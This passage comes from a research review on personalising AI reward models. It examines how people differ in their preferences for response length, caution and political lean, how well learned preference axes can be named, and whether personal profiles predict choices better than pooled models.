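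This is a lasting difference between people, but it may not be a difference in what they like, because the classification ignores which model won and depends partly on how readily someone calls a tie. Prolific also fitted mixture models with several classes of preference, but these models were no better at predicting the winner.

### Do learned axes have plain names?

A company that lets users adjust an axis has to name it, so it matters whether the axis has a name people would recognise. Movva and colleagues tested this by having a language model read a feature's description and judge which response in each of 300 pairs fitted it better, then correlating these judgments with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 sparse autoencoder features had descriptions that passed a significance test, but only 4.9 of the top 32 principal components did. This is a problem for methods such as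 Decomposed Reward Models, whose axes may predict choices well without having a clear meaning.

Even the better names describe their features only loosely. The average correlation for the sparse autoencoder features was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in its feature. But the descriptions do capture something people notice. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones.

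*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts features inside the reward model and uses GPT-4o to name them. The researchers call a feature positive or negative depending on whether it goes with people's choices on average. One positive feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. But opposite tastes cancel out in an average, so this sorting would miss the features that divide people most evenly.

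Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, instead change the training so that the reward functions become easier to name. Their model has K reward functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

With ordinary training, the router spreads the weight almost evenly and the experts behave much alike. The researchers added penalties that encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt but all of them across prompts, and that discourage correlation between the experts' judgments. They tested this on Reddit posts about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics. For each expert, they took the 50 posts to which the router gave it the most weight. With the penalties, 85% of these posts came from the expert's main category, compared with 61% without them. The penalties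 lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, but by only one point on a larger and more varied dataset.

The router's weights $\pi_k(x)$ depend on the prompt $x$ and not on the rater, so two people who ask the same question get the same reward function. The experts have plain descriptions, but these describe kinds of request rather than people's tastes. For example, one expert handles prompts that ask "to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and another handles requests for summaries.

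The experts may still be useful for building personal rewards. Wang and colleagues froze them and adjusted the router using 50 choices that favoured one attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same model trained without the penalties gained 9.6 points to reach 53.5%. But a person's preferences are much more complex than a single attribute, and the gain was only 2.5 points on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users.

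Another common way to name an axis is to compare it with directions for known concepts. To find a direction for confidence, a researcher has a language model write pairs of texts, one confident and one hesitant, and averages the differences between their embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts, giving two language models the same instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions for each concept.

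| Concept | Similarity between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Random error can't explain the disagreement, because directions estimated from two halves of one model's texts had similarities of 0.85 to 0.99. Both models also followed the instructions for repetition, yet the same axis could appear to reward repetition when one model wrote the examples and penalise it when the other did.

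This matters more because the matches that researchers interpret can be very weak. In Community Alignment, the similarities between the concepts and the population direction were only about 0.03 to 0.08. That can still be more than chance in an embedding of 4,096 numbers, where the similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. But with the second model's examples, the match with diversity no longer exceeded chance. These problems add to that of rotation, which already lets different sets of axes describe the same raters equally well.

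Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models. Averaging would make the names depend less on one model's writing, but it may not help when the concepts overlap. The eleven concepts they used to interpret the population direction amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for safety and values had a similarity of 0.98, so an axis that matched one would match the other almost equally well.

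## How far do people differ on length, caution and political lean?

A researcher can choose a feature that already has a plain name, usually length, caution or political lean, and measure how much each person rewards it. This avoids the difficulty of naming axes extracted from the data. There is now a fairly good estimate of how much people differ on length and how lasting the differences are. Research on caution and political lean mostly compares groups of people judging the same material, which shows that tastes differ but not how firmly any one person holds them.

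### Length

In their reanalysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues compared responses that the same person saw side by side, using 29,347 responses and the 1,396 people who rated them. They counted the words, lists, headings and certain phrases in each response. They classed phrases such as "as a language model" as refusal or disclaimer language, and phrases such as "seek professional advice" as caution.

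For each feature, they split a person's weight in a given conversation into three parts:

$$\text{weight}_{u,c} = \beta + b_u + d_c$$

Here $\beta$ is the average weight, $b_u$ is person $u$'s lasting deviation from it, and $d_c$ is a deviation specific to conversation $c$. The spread between people is the standard deviation of $b_u$. The table gives effects in rating points (on a 1 to 100 scale) per standard deviation of the feature among responses to the same prompt.

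| Feature of the response | Average effect | Spread between people | Spread, adjusted for use of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 4.39 | 0.17 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | 3.43 | 0.12 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Coherence (no cut-offs or repetition) | +1.58 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

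Some people use more of the rating scale than others, so for the last column Chen and colleagues divided each person's ratings by how much that person's scores usually vary within a conversation. After this adjustment, people no longer differ detectably in how much they reward relevance, although relevance has the second-largest average effect in the table. People differ more in how refusal language affects their ratings, even though its average effect is smaller.

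On the adjusted scale, the average weight on length is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer the shorter response. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates for Arena also imply about 9%, despite different prompts, models and raters. In both datasets, people differ mostly in how strongly they prefer longer responses.

PRISM's responses were deliberately short, with a median of 57 words, so the data can't show how many people would want 200 words rather than 1,000. The average effect of length also falls from 5.56 points to 1.84 when participants compare two responses from the same model later in a conversation, so adding words to a given response would probably raise its rating less than the 5.56-point figure suggests. In Community Alignment, choosing the winner by word count is right only 50.8% of the time, but an average effect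 near zero can hide large differences between people, as it did for Ana and Ben.

The lasting differences in the length weight appear to be real. Chen and colleagues compared models with and without the $b_u$ term using a likelihood ratio, which is larger the more the term improves the fit. The ratio for length was 103, but it never exceeded 5.7 in 100 simulated datasets with no lasting differences between people. The spread was 0.17 after allowing for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt, so the result wasn't due to some people habitually writing longer prompts, which tend to call for longer answers. The same test also detected lasting differences in the weights for refusal language, coherence, lists and headings, and the density of names and numbers, after correction for testing twelve features.

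A simpler check with fewer assumptions was inconclusive. It estimates the variance of people's length weights by comparing each person's weight in one half of their conversations with their weight in the other half. The 95% interval ran from −10 to 20 squared rating points, which includes both zero and 19, the square of the 4.39 in the table. The case for stable differences in length preference therefore depends on the more elaborate model.

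Estimating one person's weight is much harder than showing that people differ. When the researchers estimated each person's length weight twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.018. To test whether this meant that people have no lasting taste in length, the researchers simulated ratings with the same people, prompts and numbers of conversations, but with a known spread in length weights between people.

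| Lasting spread in the simulation | Correlation between halves, for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| As estimated from PRISM | 0.044 |
| Twice as large | 0.133 |

Even if the estimated spread is correct, the correlation should be close to zero, because half of a typical person's history is only three conversations, and the responses in them may differ little in length.

### Asking people about length

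PRISM's participants could write feedback in their own words after each conversation, and these comments reveal preferences about length that their general priorities do not. By Chen and colleagues' count, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% for longer or more detailed ones. The real shares are probably higher, because the detection rules missed about four in five of these requests.

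People who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight. Someone who asked in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6 points lower than someone who never asked, enough to cancel the average preference for longer responses. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it can't be due only to people describing choices they had already made. Oddly, requests for shorter responses had no detectable link with the length weight in the same conversation.

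In PRISM's opening survey, participants said how important general qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. The importance they gave each quality relative to the others did not predict how strongly they favored longer responses. But people who gave higher absolute importance to a model reflecting their values favored longer responses somewhat less, which the researchers had not expected.

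Still, people whose general priorities put relatively more weight on a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. Someone who says they want helpful answers may well mean it, but we wouldn't know from that whether they find long answers helpful.

### Caution

A cautious model may refuse more requests, or it may answer and add warnings. PRISM data suggest that people react differently to the two. Refusal or disclaimer language lowers a response's score by 2.14 points on average, but this effect has a spread of 3.43 across people, which would imply that roughly a quarter of them score responses higher for it. Caution phrases have almost no average effect, and people do not differ detectably in how they weigh them.

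The figure of a quarter is unreliable, because the same calculation implies that more than a quarter of people prefer responses that break off or repeat themselves, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the weights do not follow a bell curve, or the features are proxies for something else. The safer conclusion is that some people mind refusals much more than others do.

People who rated safety as relatively important penalised refusals slightly less, by 0.40 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance. But they gave higher ratings to models that others saw as safe, so counting phrases may miss much of what people mean by safety. It also doesn't distinguish between refusing to help with a crime and refusing to answer a harmless question.

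Other studies ask people directly whether something is safe or harmful. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. *GRASP* (2023) analyses one part of it, in which more than a hundred US raters judged the same 350 conversations, rating each on 16 kinds of safety problem. The people in these conversations had been trying to provoke the chatbot. Because the raters all judged the same items, the data are almost ideal for factor analysis. But *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error, poor task design and low-quality items.

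*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses multilevel models to study how different groups of raters see safety. These models estimate differences between groups and between individuals together, and pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average. This is useful for combinations such as older women of a particular ethnicity, because the sample may include only a few of them.

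In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters all judged the same 150 prompts. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in harm ratings, far more than the raters' own traits did (see below). People rated prompts as more harmful when they involved immediate dangers, such as harm to children, and as less harmful when the risk was social or psychological. These judgments are moderately consistent when prompts are reworded, as discussed earlier.

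However, people who agree that a request is harmful may still differ in how cautious a response they want. For example, one person may want the model to refuse a question about methods of self-harm, while another wants it to answer gently and suggest where to find help. Li and colleagues studied prompts instead of responses, partly so that their results would not depend on a particular model. *PluriHarms* therefore can't show which response each person would prefer.

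In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity, sensitivity, emotional awareness, stereotypical bias and helpfulness of five model responses to prompts about gender. The model had no safety training, so many of the responses may have been offensive. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, but this counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

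Some of these disagreements were related to gender and political lean. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did. These percentages probably refer to the odds of a higher rating, because the regression models odds. On that reading, if a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that a response was toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity or helpfulness. Each person rated only five responses, which is too few to tell whether someone who found one response toxic would be strict about others too.

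### Political lean

People differ more clearly in which political lean they prefer than in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of twenty controversial issues, such as abortion or gun control. Participants then rated one response per issue without knowing which model had written it. The researchers had GPT 5.4 write some responses from one side's perspective and others with a short paragraph for each side. They also included several models' default answers. The table shows average approval, from 0 ("strongly disagree" that "I approve of this AI response") to 1 ("strongly agree").

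| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If we weight the two sides equally, the liberal and conservative responses both have an average approval of 0.61. Political lean therefore has no average effect in this comparison, even though each side rates its own perspective about one step higher than the other side's on the five-point approval scale.

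The balanced response does better than halfway between the two. Suppose the liberal response is at −1 on an axis of political lean, the balanced one at 0 and the conservative one at +1. The averages then fit these curves:

$$\text{liberal side: } 0.69 - 0.135x - 0.075x^2$$
$$\text{conservative side: } 0.68 + 0.135x - 0.075x^2$$

Both curves have the same squared term, and their weights on lean are equal in size and opposite in sign. An ideal-point model would produce this pattern, with a best point of −0.9 for the liberal side and +0.9 for the conservative side. However, a quadratic curve will always fit three points, and the balanced response may not lie exactly midway. Each side also includes people with milder and stronger views, whose best points may be quite different.

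The small drop in approval for balanced responses may matter more to a designer than the exact shape of the curve. Moving from a response that takes someone's side to a balanced one lowers their approval by less than 10% on average. The drop is larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on shifting police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues trace these drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But when people were asked whether a response was fair, moving from a one-sided response to a balanced one lowered agreement by 2% or less.

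People's politics also affect how much slant they see. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which more than 10,000 Americans judged how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The two groups largely agreed on the direction of the slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that advises voters, also found that people were more likely to perceive bias the further right they placed themselves.

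Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that each party rated responses slanted its own way higher in quality than the other party did, but that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted responses highest. This seems to contradict Stray and colleagues, whose participants most approved of responses that took their side. The results may differ because of who judged the slant. Hall and colleagues relied on participants, who may see a response they agree with as unslanted, while Stray and colleagues fixed each response's perspective in advance.

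*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning bot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot, so we can't assume that everybody wants a model that shares their politics.

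A single political setting would also simplify people's opinions. Stray and colleagues applied principal components analysis to participants' positions on the issues and found that the main axis ran from liberal to conservative. But positions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to that axis, and many people gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. These are opinions about policy rather than choices between responses, and each person answered for only four of the twenty issues. Still, they suggest that a single liberal-conservative score would often be a poor predictor of how a person reacts to a political response. Both large studies cover only the United States, and people elsewhere may differ more on another dimension, such as traditional versus secular values.

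None of these results shows how stable a person's taste for political slant is. Someone may hold the same position on abortion for years while their tolerance for a one-sided answer depends on whether they are preparing for a debate or trying to understand the other side.

### Are the three axes independent?

None of the studies cited here measured how the same people weigh length, caution and political lean in responses, so we don't know whether people who like long answers also dislike refusals, or whether either preference is related to the political lean they prefer. We also don't know whether one number per person could summarise all three preferences.

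PRISM could be used to answer part of this question, since it contains many ratings of responses that differ in both length and refusal language. But Chen and colleagues let people's weights vary on only one feature at a time, so they don't report correlations between the weights. The spreads they report for length and for refusals may partly measure the same differences between people. Suppose refusals tend to be short, and a rater dislikes refusals more than most people do but has no strong feelings about length. A model that gives this rater their own weight on length, but not on refusals, will probably estimate that they like long responses.

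Correlating each person's estimated weights for length and refusal language would not help much. In simulations based on PRISM's estimated spreads, the correlation between estimates from two halves of the conversations was 0.044 for length and 0.024 for refusal language. Even if the two tastes were perfectly correlated, the correlation between a length estimate from one half and a refusal estimate from the other would be only about 0.03. It would be better to extend the model to let both weights vary together and estimate their correlation across the whole population, just as Chen and colleagues estimated the spread in length without knowing any one person's weight precisely.

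The little evidence on politics and caution is indirect and mixed. In *PluriHarms*, liberals tended to rate prompts as less harmful than conservatives did, whereas Ali and colleagues found no significant political difference in ratings of toxicity. The tasks differ so much that both findings could be right. PRISM can't connect these judgments to politics as precisely because, as Stray and colleagues point out, it doesn't record participants' positions on political issues.

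A direct test would have the same people compare responses that vary separately in length, caution and political lean. Each prompt would need eight responses to cover every combination of short or long, cautious or direct, and left-leaning or right-leaning. Adding a politically balanced option would raise this to twelve, but it would show whether people prefer a middle position. Each person would need to judge responses to many prompts, ideally repeating some a few weeks later.

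### How much do demographics explain?

The evidence suggests that age, gender, education and similar traits predict people's weights only a little, so they would be of little help to a company that wants to adjust its model to a new user before seeing any of that user's choices.

In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to act in combination. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and more educated people gave lower ones. Most of the variation is between prompts, which raters' traits cannot explain, so the low percentages do not by themselves mean that traits explain little of the disagreement between raters.

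But some of the 2.3% may be due to chance. The model used ten traits as significant predictors, and ten random traits would explain about 10% of the differences in average strictness between 100 people. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation in ratings, chance alone would account for about 2% of the total. The model also had no separate term for each rater's strictness, so it treated a person's 150 ratings as largely independent evidence about that person's traits. This probably makes the traits look more statistically significant than they are.

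The groups in Ali and colleagues' study differed more on some scales. Black participants had 58% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher sensitivity rating, if the study's percentages refer to odds, and people in their fifties found responses less helpful than younger people did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a measure of agreement about toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A separate model for each group would still give many of its members answers they dislike.

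Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which of two responses a PRISM participant rated higher. A model with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. Letting the weights depend on demographics and experience with AI lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the links the model found between traits and tastes in one set of people didn't hold for others. Using requests for shorter or longer responses and comments about formatting raised accuracy by 0.13 points, and no other kind of personal information did better. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, which still treated everyone alike, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

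## Do personal profiles predict choices better than the population average?

A new user's age, politics and stated priorities do little to predict which responses that user will choose. The user's earlier choices should be better predictors. If users differ along a few axes, a researcher can use some of a user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each axis, then use those weights to predict the rest.

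Predicting new choices is the strongest test of whether people differ along a few dimensions, because a pattern that a factor model or cluster analysis finds by chance won't improve those predictions.

To justify storing a profile, personal weights should predict a rater's choices better than the population direction, which can be applied to anyone without one. They should also predict those choices better than another rater's weights do. A model with personal weights has more parameters than a pooled one, so it may beat the population direction only because it captures shared tastes better. Swapping two raters' weights keeps that advantage and removes only the match between the weights and the person.

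Ana and Ben have opposite preferences about length, so each person's own weights predict their choices much better than the population direction or the other person's weights do. On pairs that differ by one unit of length, Ana's own weights predict 73% of her choices, the population direction predicts 50%, and Ben's weights predict 27%.

### Shared and personal weights on real choices

Eldagla and colleagues used a method called Reward Basis Decomposition to split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, which makes it easy to compare personal profiles with the population average. After fitting the model, they set every deviation to zero and measured how much accuracy changed.

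They applied it to 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The response embeddings came from an existing reward model, which correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices without further training. The shared part raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. The personal part changed it by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

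The model penalises large deviations, and too strong a penalty could erase real differences between people, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths. Even with no penalty, the personal part changed accuracy by only −0.0012 ± 0.0024. The personal part also made no difference to accuracy for the 37 annotators who had made at least 250 comparisons.

The researchers then froze the shared part and fitted deviations for 60 new annotators. The population direction predicted 66.6% of these people's choices, almost three percentage points more than the original reward model, although it had not been fitted to them. Adding the personal deviations did not improve accuracy.

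| Comparisons from each new annotator | Accuracy with personal deviation | Difference from population direction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

In both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own direction also predicted their choices no better than someone else's direction did. The PRISM result is weaker evidence because its participants made far fewer comparisons.

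### Could the method have found personal tastes?

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected real differences. Eldagla and colleagues checked this with 60 simulated raters, who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. The raters all judged responses from the same pool, and at least two raters disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs.

Each rater made about 240 comparisons, much like the annotators in Community Alignment. In one run, a rater's own direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, while a single direction for all raters predicted 52%. Over four runs, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by an average of 40 percentage points.

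These raters were easier to tell apart than people are because their preferences never changed and the researchers had removed pairs on which a rater was almost indifferent.

In another check, the researchers used the responses in PRISM and picked one direction in the embedding. They removed any existing preference along it and added an artificial one, which was opposite for two groups of participants. This raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83, with only 15 pairs per person. A separate direction for each person predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single pooled direction.

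But the artificial preference was very strong. It separated the two responses in each pair by half the typical distance between real responses, all along one direction. If real differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair would differ along any one of them by only 1/64 of the typical distance. Real differences are spread less evenly, but most tastes would still produce a much less conspicuous split than the one tested. The check makes a sharp division of PRISM's participants into two camps unlikely, provided the embedding represents whatever divides them. Weaker tastes could still have gone undetected, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

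### The formatting error in LoRe

These results seem to contradict *LoRe*, which reported that personal weights predicted choices on PRISM with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. For participants who were not in the training data, the gain was ten points, using about four comparisons from each. If *LoRe*'s figures are correct, they would be strong evidence that a few axes capture much of how people's preferences differ.

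However, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with the paper. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list containing the text. The rejected responses reached the reward model with the list's brackets and quotation marks still attached, so the model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation without learning what people like. The held-out choices had the same flaw, so testing on them did not expose it.

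The released code formatted the two responses differently and gave a held-out accuracy of about 0.98. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. They also corrected a second error, which had made the code use an internal part of the reward model instead of its final scoring layer.

Eldagla and colleagues report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates the formatting error also affected the published accuracies. How it did so is unclear, because a pooled model trained on the same text should also have learned to use the brackets, yet its published accuracy is only 62.5%. Until somebody repeats the comparison with corrected data, the ten-point gain is not good evidence of personal tastes.

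On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of held-out choices, because it had largely memorised its training data. With one reward function, which leaves less room for memorising, it nearly matched the original reward model.

*LoRe* also reports a gain on real summaries of Reddit posts, which Eldagla and colleagues did not retest. With 100 training comparisons from each of 20 workers, LoRe reached 65.6% accuracy and a pooled model 60.0%. With 150 from each, accuracy was 66.5% and 63.7%, and the gap fell from 5.6 points to 2.8. The workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, and a pooled model trained on more of those pairs might have closed the rest of the gap.

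### Returning PRISM participants try their own models

Most personalisation studies predict choices between responses that already exist. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead had people talk to models trained on their own past ratings. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which.

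The first model was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a second copy on all participants' PRISM ratings, using a method that makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. They trained a third copy on the same ratings but also gave it a profile of each participant. The fourth model received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

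The learned profiles have the same structure as the weights in a low-rank reward model:

$$e_u = w_{u,1}V_1 + w_{u,2}V_2 + \dots + w_{u,K}V_K$$

All participants share the components $V_k$, and each has personal weights $w_{u,k}$. But here a component is a block of numbers that the language model processes before the prompt, as if it were ten extra tokens (short pieces of text). The model's responses can depend on the profile in complicated ways, and training adjusted the model along with the profiles, so the test doesn't rely on a frozen embedding or on rewards that are weighted sums.

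In each of four rounds, participants wrote a prompt, picked their favourite of the four responses, and talked to all four models for at least two minutes. The topics were open choice, personal values, controversial issues and emotional wellbeing. The table compares the learned-profile and pooled-training models. "Original" means the unmodified Llama model, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Measure | Personal | Pooled | p-value for personal against pooled |
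|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | See next row |
| Odds of being the favourite, relative to original | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to original | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to original | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | 0.035 after correction |
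| Hypothetical weekly price, relative to original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0.052 after correction |

Pooled training alone accounts for three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The fitted odds imply that participants choosing only between the personal and pooled models' first responses would have preferred the personal model's about 53% of the time (95% interval roughly 50% to 56%). The personal model may well be slightly better, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

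Even this small advantage may not come from matching people with their own profiles. Nobody tested the personal model with another participant's profile, or with the generic profile the researchers trained for unknown users. The two models also had different training objectives, so the personal one might have been slightly better for everyone.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the profiles capture individual tastes beyond a preference for longer responses. Both trained models wrote longer responses than the original, and every extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personal model still had a clear advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This fits their explanation, but a general difference in quality between the two trained models would produce the same result.

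The pooled model may also have been partly personalised. People who ask different questions may want different kinds of answer, and a model can learn this from the prompts without knowing who wrote them. If participants returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier, pooled training would already have fitted the model to some of their individual preferences.

The model with written descriptions did worse than the original, at odds of 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92), largely because its responses were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts for this condition, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

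### Methods that report larger gains

For several other methods, the reported gains from personal information range from five to twenty-five points. Such a gain is evidence of lasting differences between people only if it is measured on real users and remains when the baseline is a well-trained pooled model.

The largest gain comes from variational preference learning, introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). A neural network converts a few of a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over hidden numbers that describe the user. The reward model uses these numbers to score a response, and the score need not be a weighted sum of the numbers. In one test, accuracy rose from 49.8% for a pooled model to 74.8%.

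That test used two artificial users. One always preferred the response with the higher helpfulness score, and the other always preferred the response with the higher honesty score. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so if each user supplies half of the remaining choices, no pooled model can predict more than 50% of them. The experiment shows that a few comparisons can reveal which of two known tastes a user has, but it does not measure how often real people differ in this way.

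Another of their datasets shows how much the results depend on which pairs are tested. Two artificial users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. On the pairs where they disagreed, the pooled model was right 63% of the time and variational preference learning 100%. On the full dataset, the pooled model was right 95% of the time, so personalization could add at most five points.

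*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses choices made by real people in Arena and PRISM. A language model generates possible explanations for some of a user's choices and keeps those that help predict other choices by the same user. It then writes a short description of the user and selects some informative past choices. Another language model, acting as a judge, uses the description and selected choices to predict what the user will prefer.

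With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The descriptions also had some connection to what people say they want. GPT-4o-mini matched 56% of them to the same person's stated wishes, compared with about 47% for random pairings of descriptions and people.

However, the judge was not trained on either dataset, so a user's past choices may have given it information about what Arena or PRISM users like in general. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model include pooled reward models that had such training.

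| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Untrained judge with personal description and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personal description and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled model beat every personalised method that did not build on it. Adding the personal description and examples to the pooled model helped slightly on Arena and hurt slightly on PRISM, but both changes are within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours the pooled model, because it could also learn from people who had made too few choices for a profile. A company would have the same advantage, so the pooled model is still a sensible baseline in practice. Ryan and colleagues recommend their method mainly for judges that have not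 been trained on pooled choices.

They also kept only prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation and pairs on which five automated judges disagreed strongly. This should have made individual tastes easier to find, which makes the lack of a clear gain over the pooled model more surprising.

He et al. provide the best positive evidence because they compared the effect of a person's own examples with that of someone else's. They asked language models to imitate 32 real, trained annotators after reading up to eight of an annotator's previous judgments. Across all settings, the models reproduced 47.7% of harmlessness judgments with the annotator's own examples and 45.0% with another annotator's. For helpfulness, the figures were 51.5% and 47.1%. Both differences are statistically significant.

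But the baseline was again an untrained judge. The best setting, which included recorded explanations of the annotators' past decisions, raised accuracy on harmlessness from 48.2% to 58.1%. He and colleagues did not test whether a pooled model trained on the annotators' judgments would do as well. On average, their method was also not reliably more accurate than always predicting the annotator's most common answer.

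Some of the information in the examples may be about how readily each annotator answered "Neutral", which seems to be a lasting habit. The examples contained equal numbers of neutral and definite answers where possible, so they didn't directly show how often someone was neutral, but they could still show how different two responses had to be before that person picked one.

To separate individual judgment from consensus, He and colleagues looked at cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The models gave the annotator's exact answer in 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong in these cases, and guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the models seem to pick up a real but small individual signal.

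Personal histories can be much more useful for other tasks. *MoF* (Park, 2026) weights a set of shared scoring functions differently for different users, based on their past behaviour. This improved predictions of the tags people give to films and the ratings they give to products. But these tasks depend on a person's own labelling habits, and the study had no pooled model of choices between responses.

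### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Researchers often test personalisation on language models that play users, because this is much cheaper than recruiting people. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by giving GPT-4o each returning participant's demographics, stated values and description of how an AI model should behave, and having it play that participant.

When GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participants' own conversations, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.99 with those from people. But GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while people ranked the personal one higher.

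GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations, and 32% after holding its own. Guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings from the same round agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, so inconsistency in people's answers explains some of GPT-4o's shortfall from 100%, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between GPT-4o and real participants.

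GPT-4o's rankings also depended on the order of the models. In the conversations it held itself, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. For people, the share ranged from 23% to 29% across the four positions on the screen. The simulated users were also more alike than real people in what they talked about, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. Tests that rely on such users can easily give a wrong estimate of how much personalisation would help.

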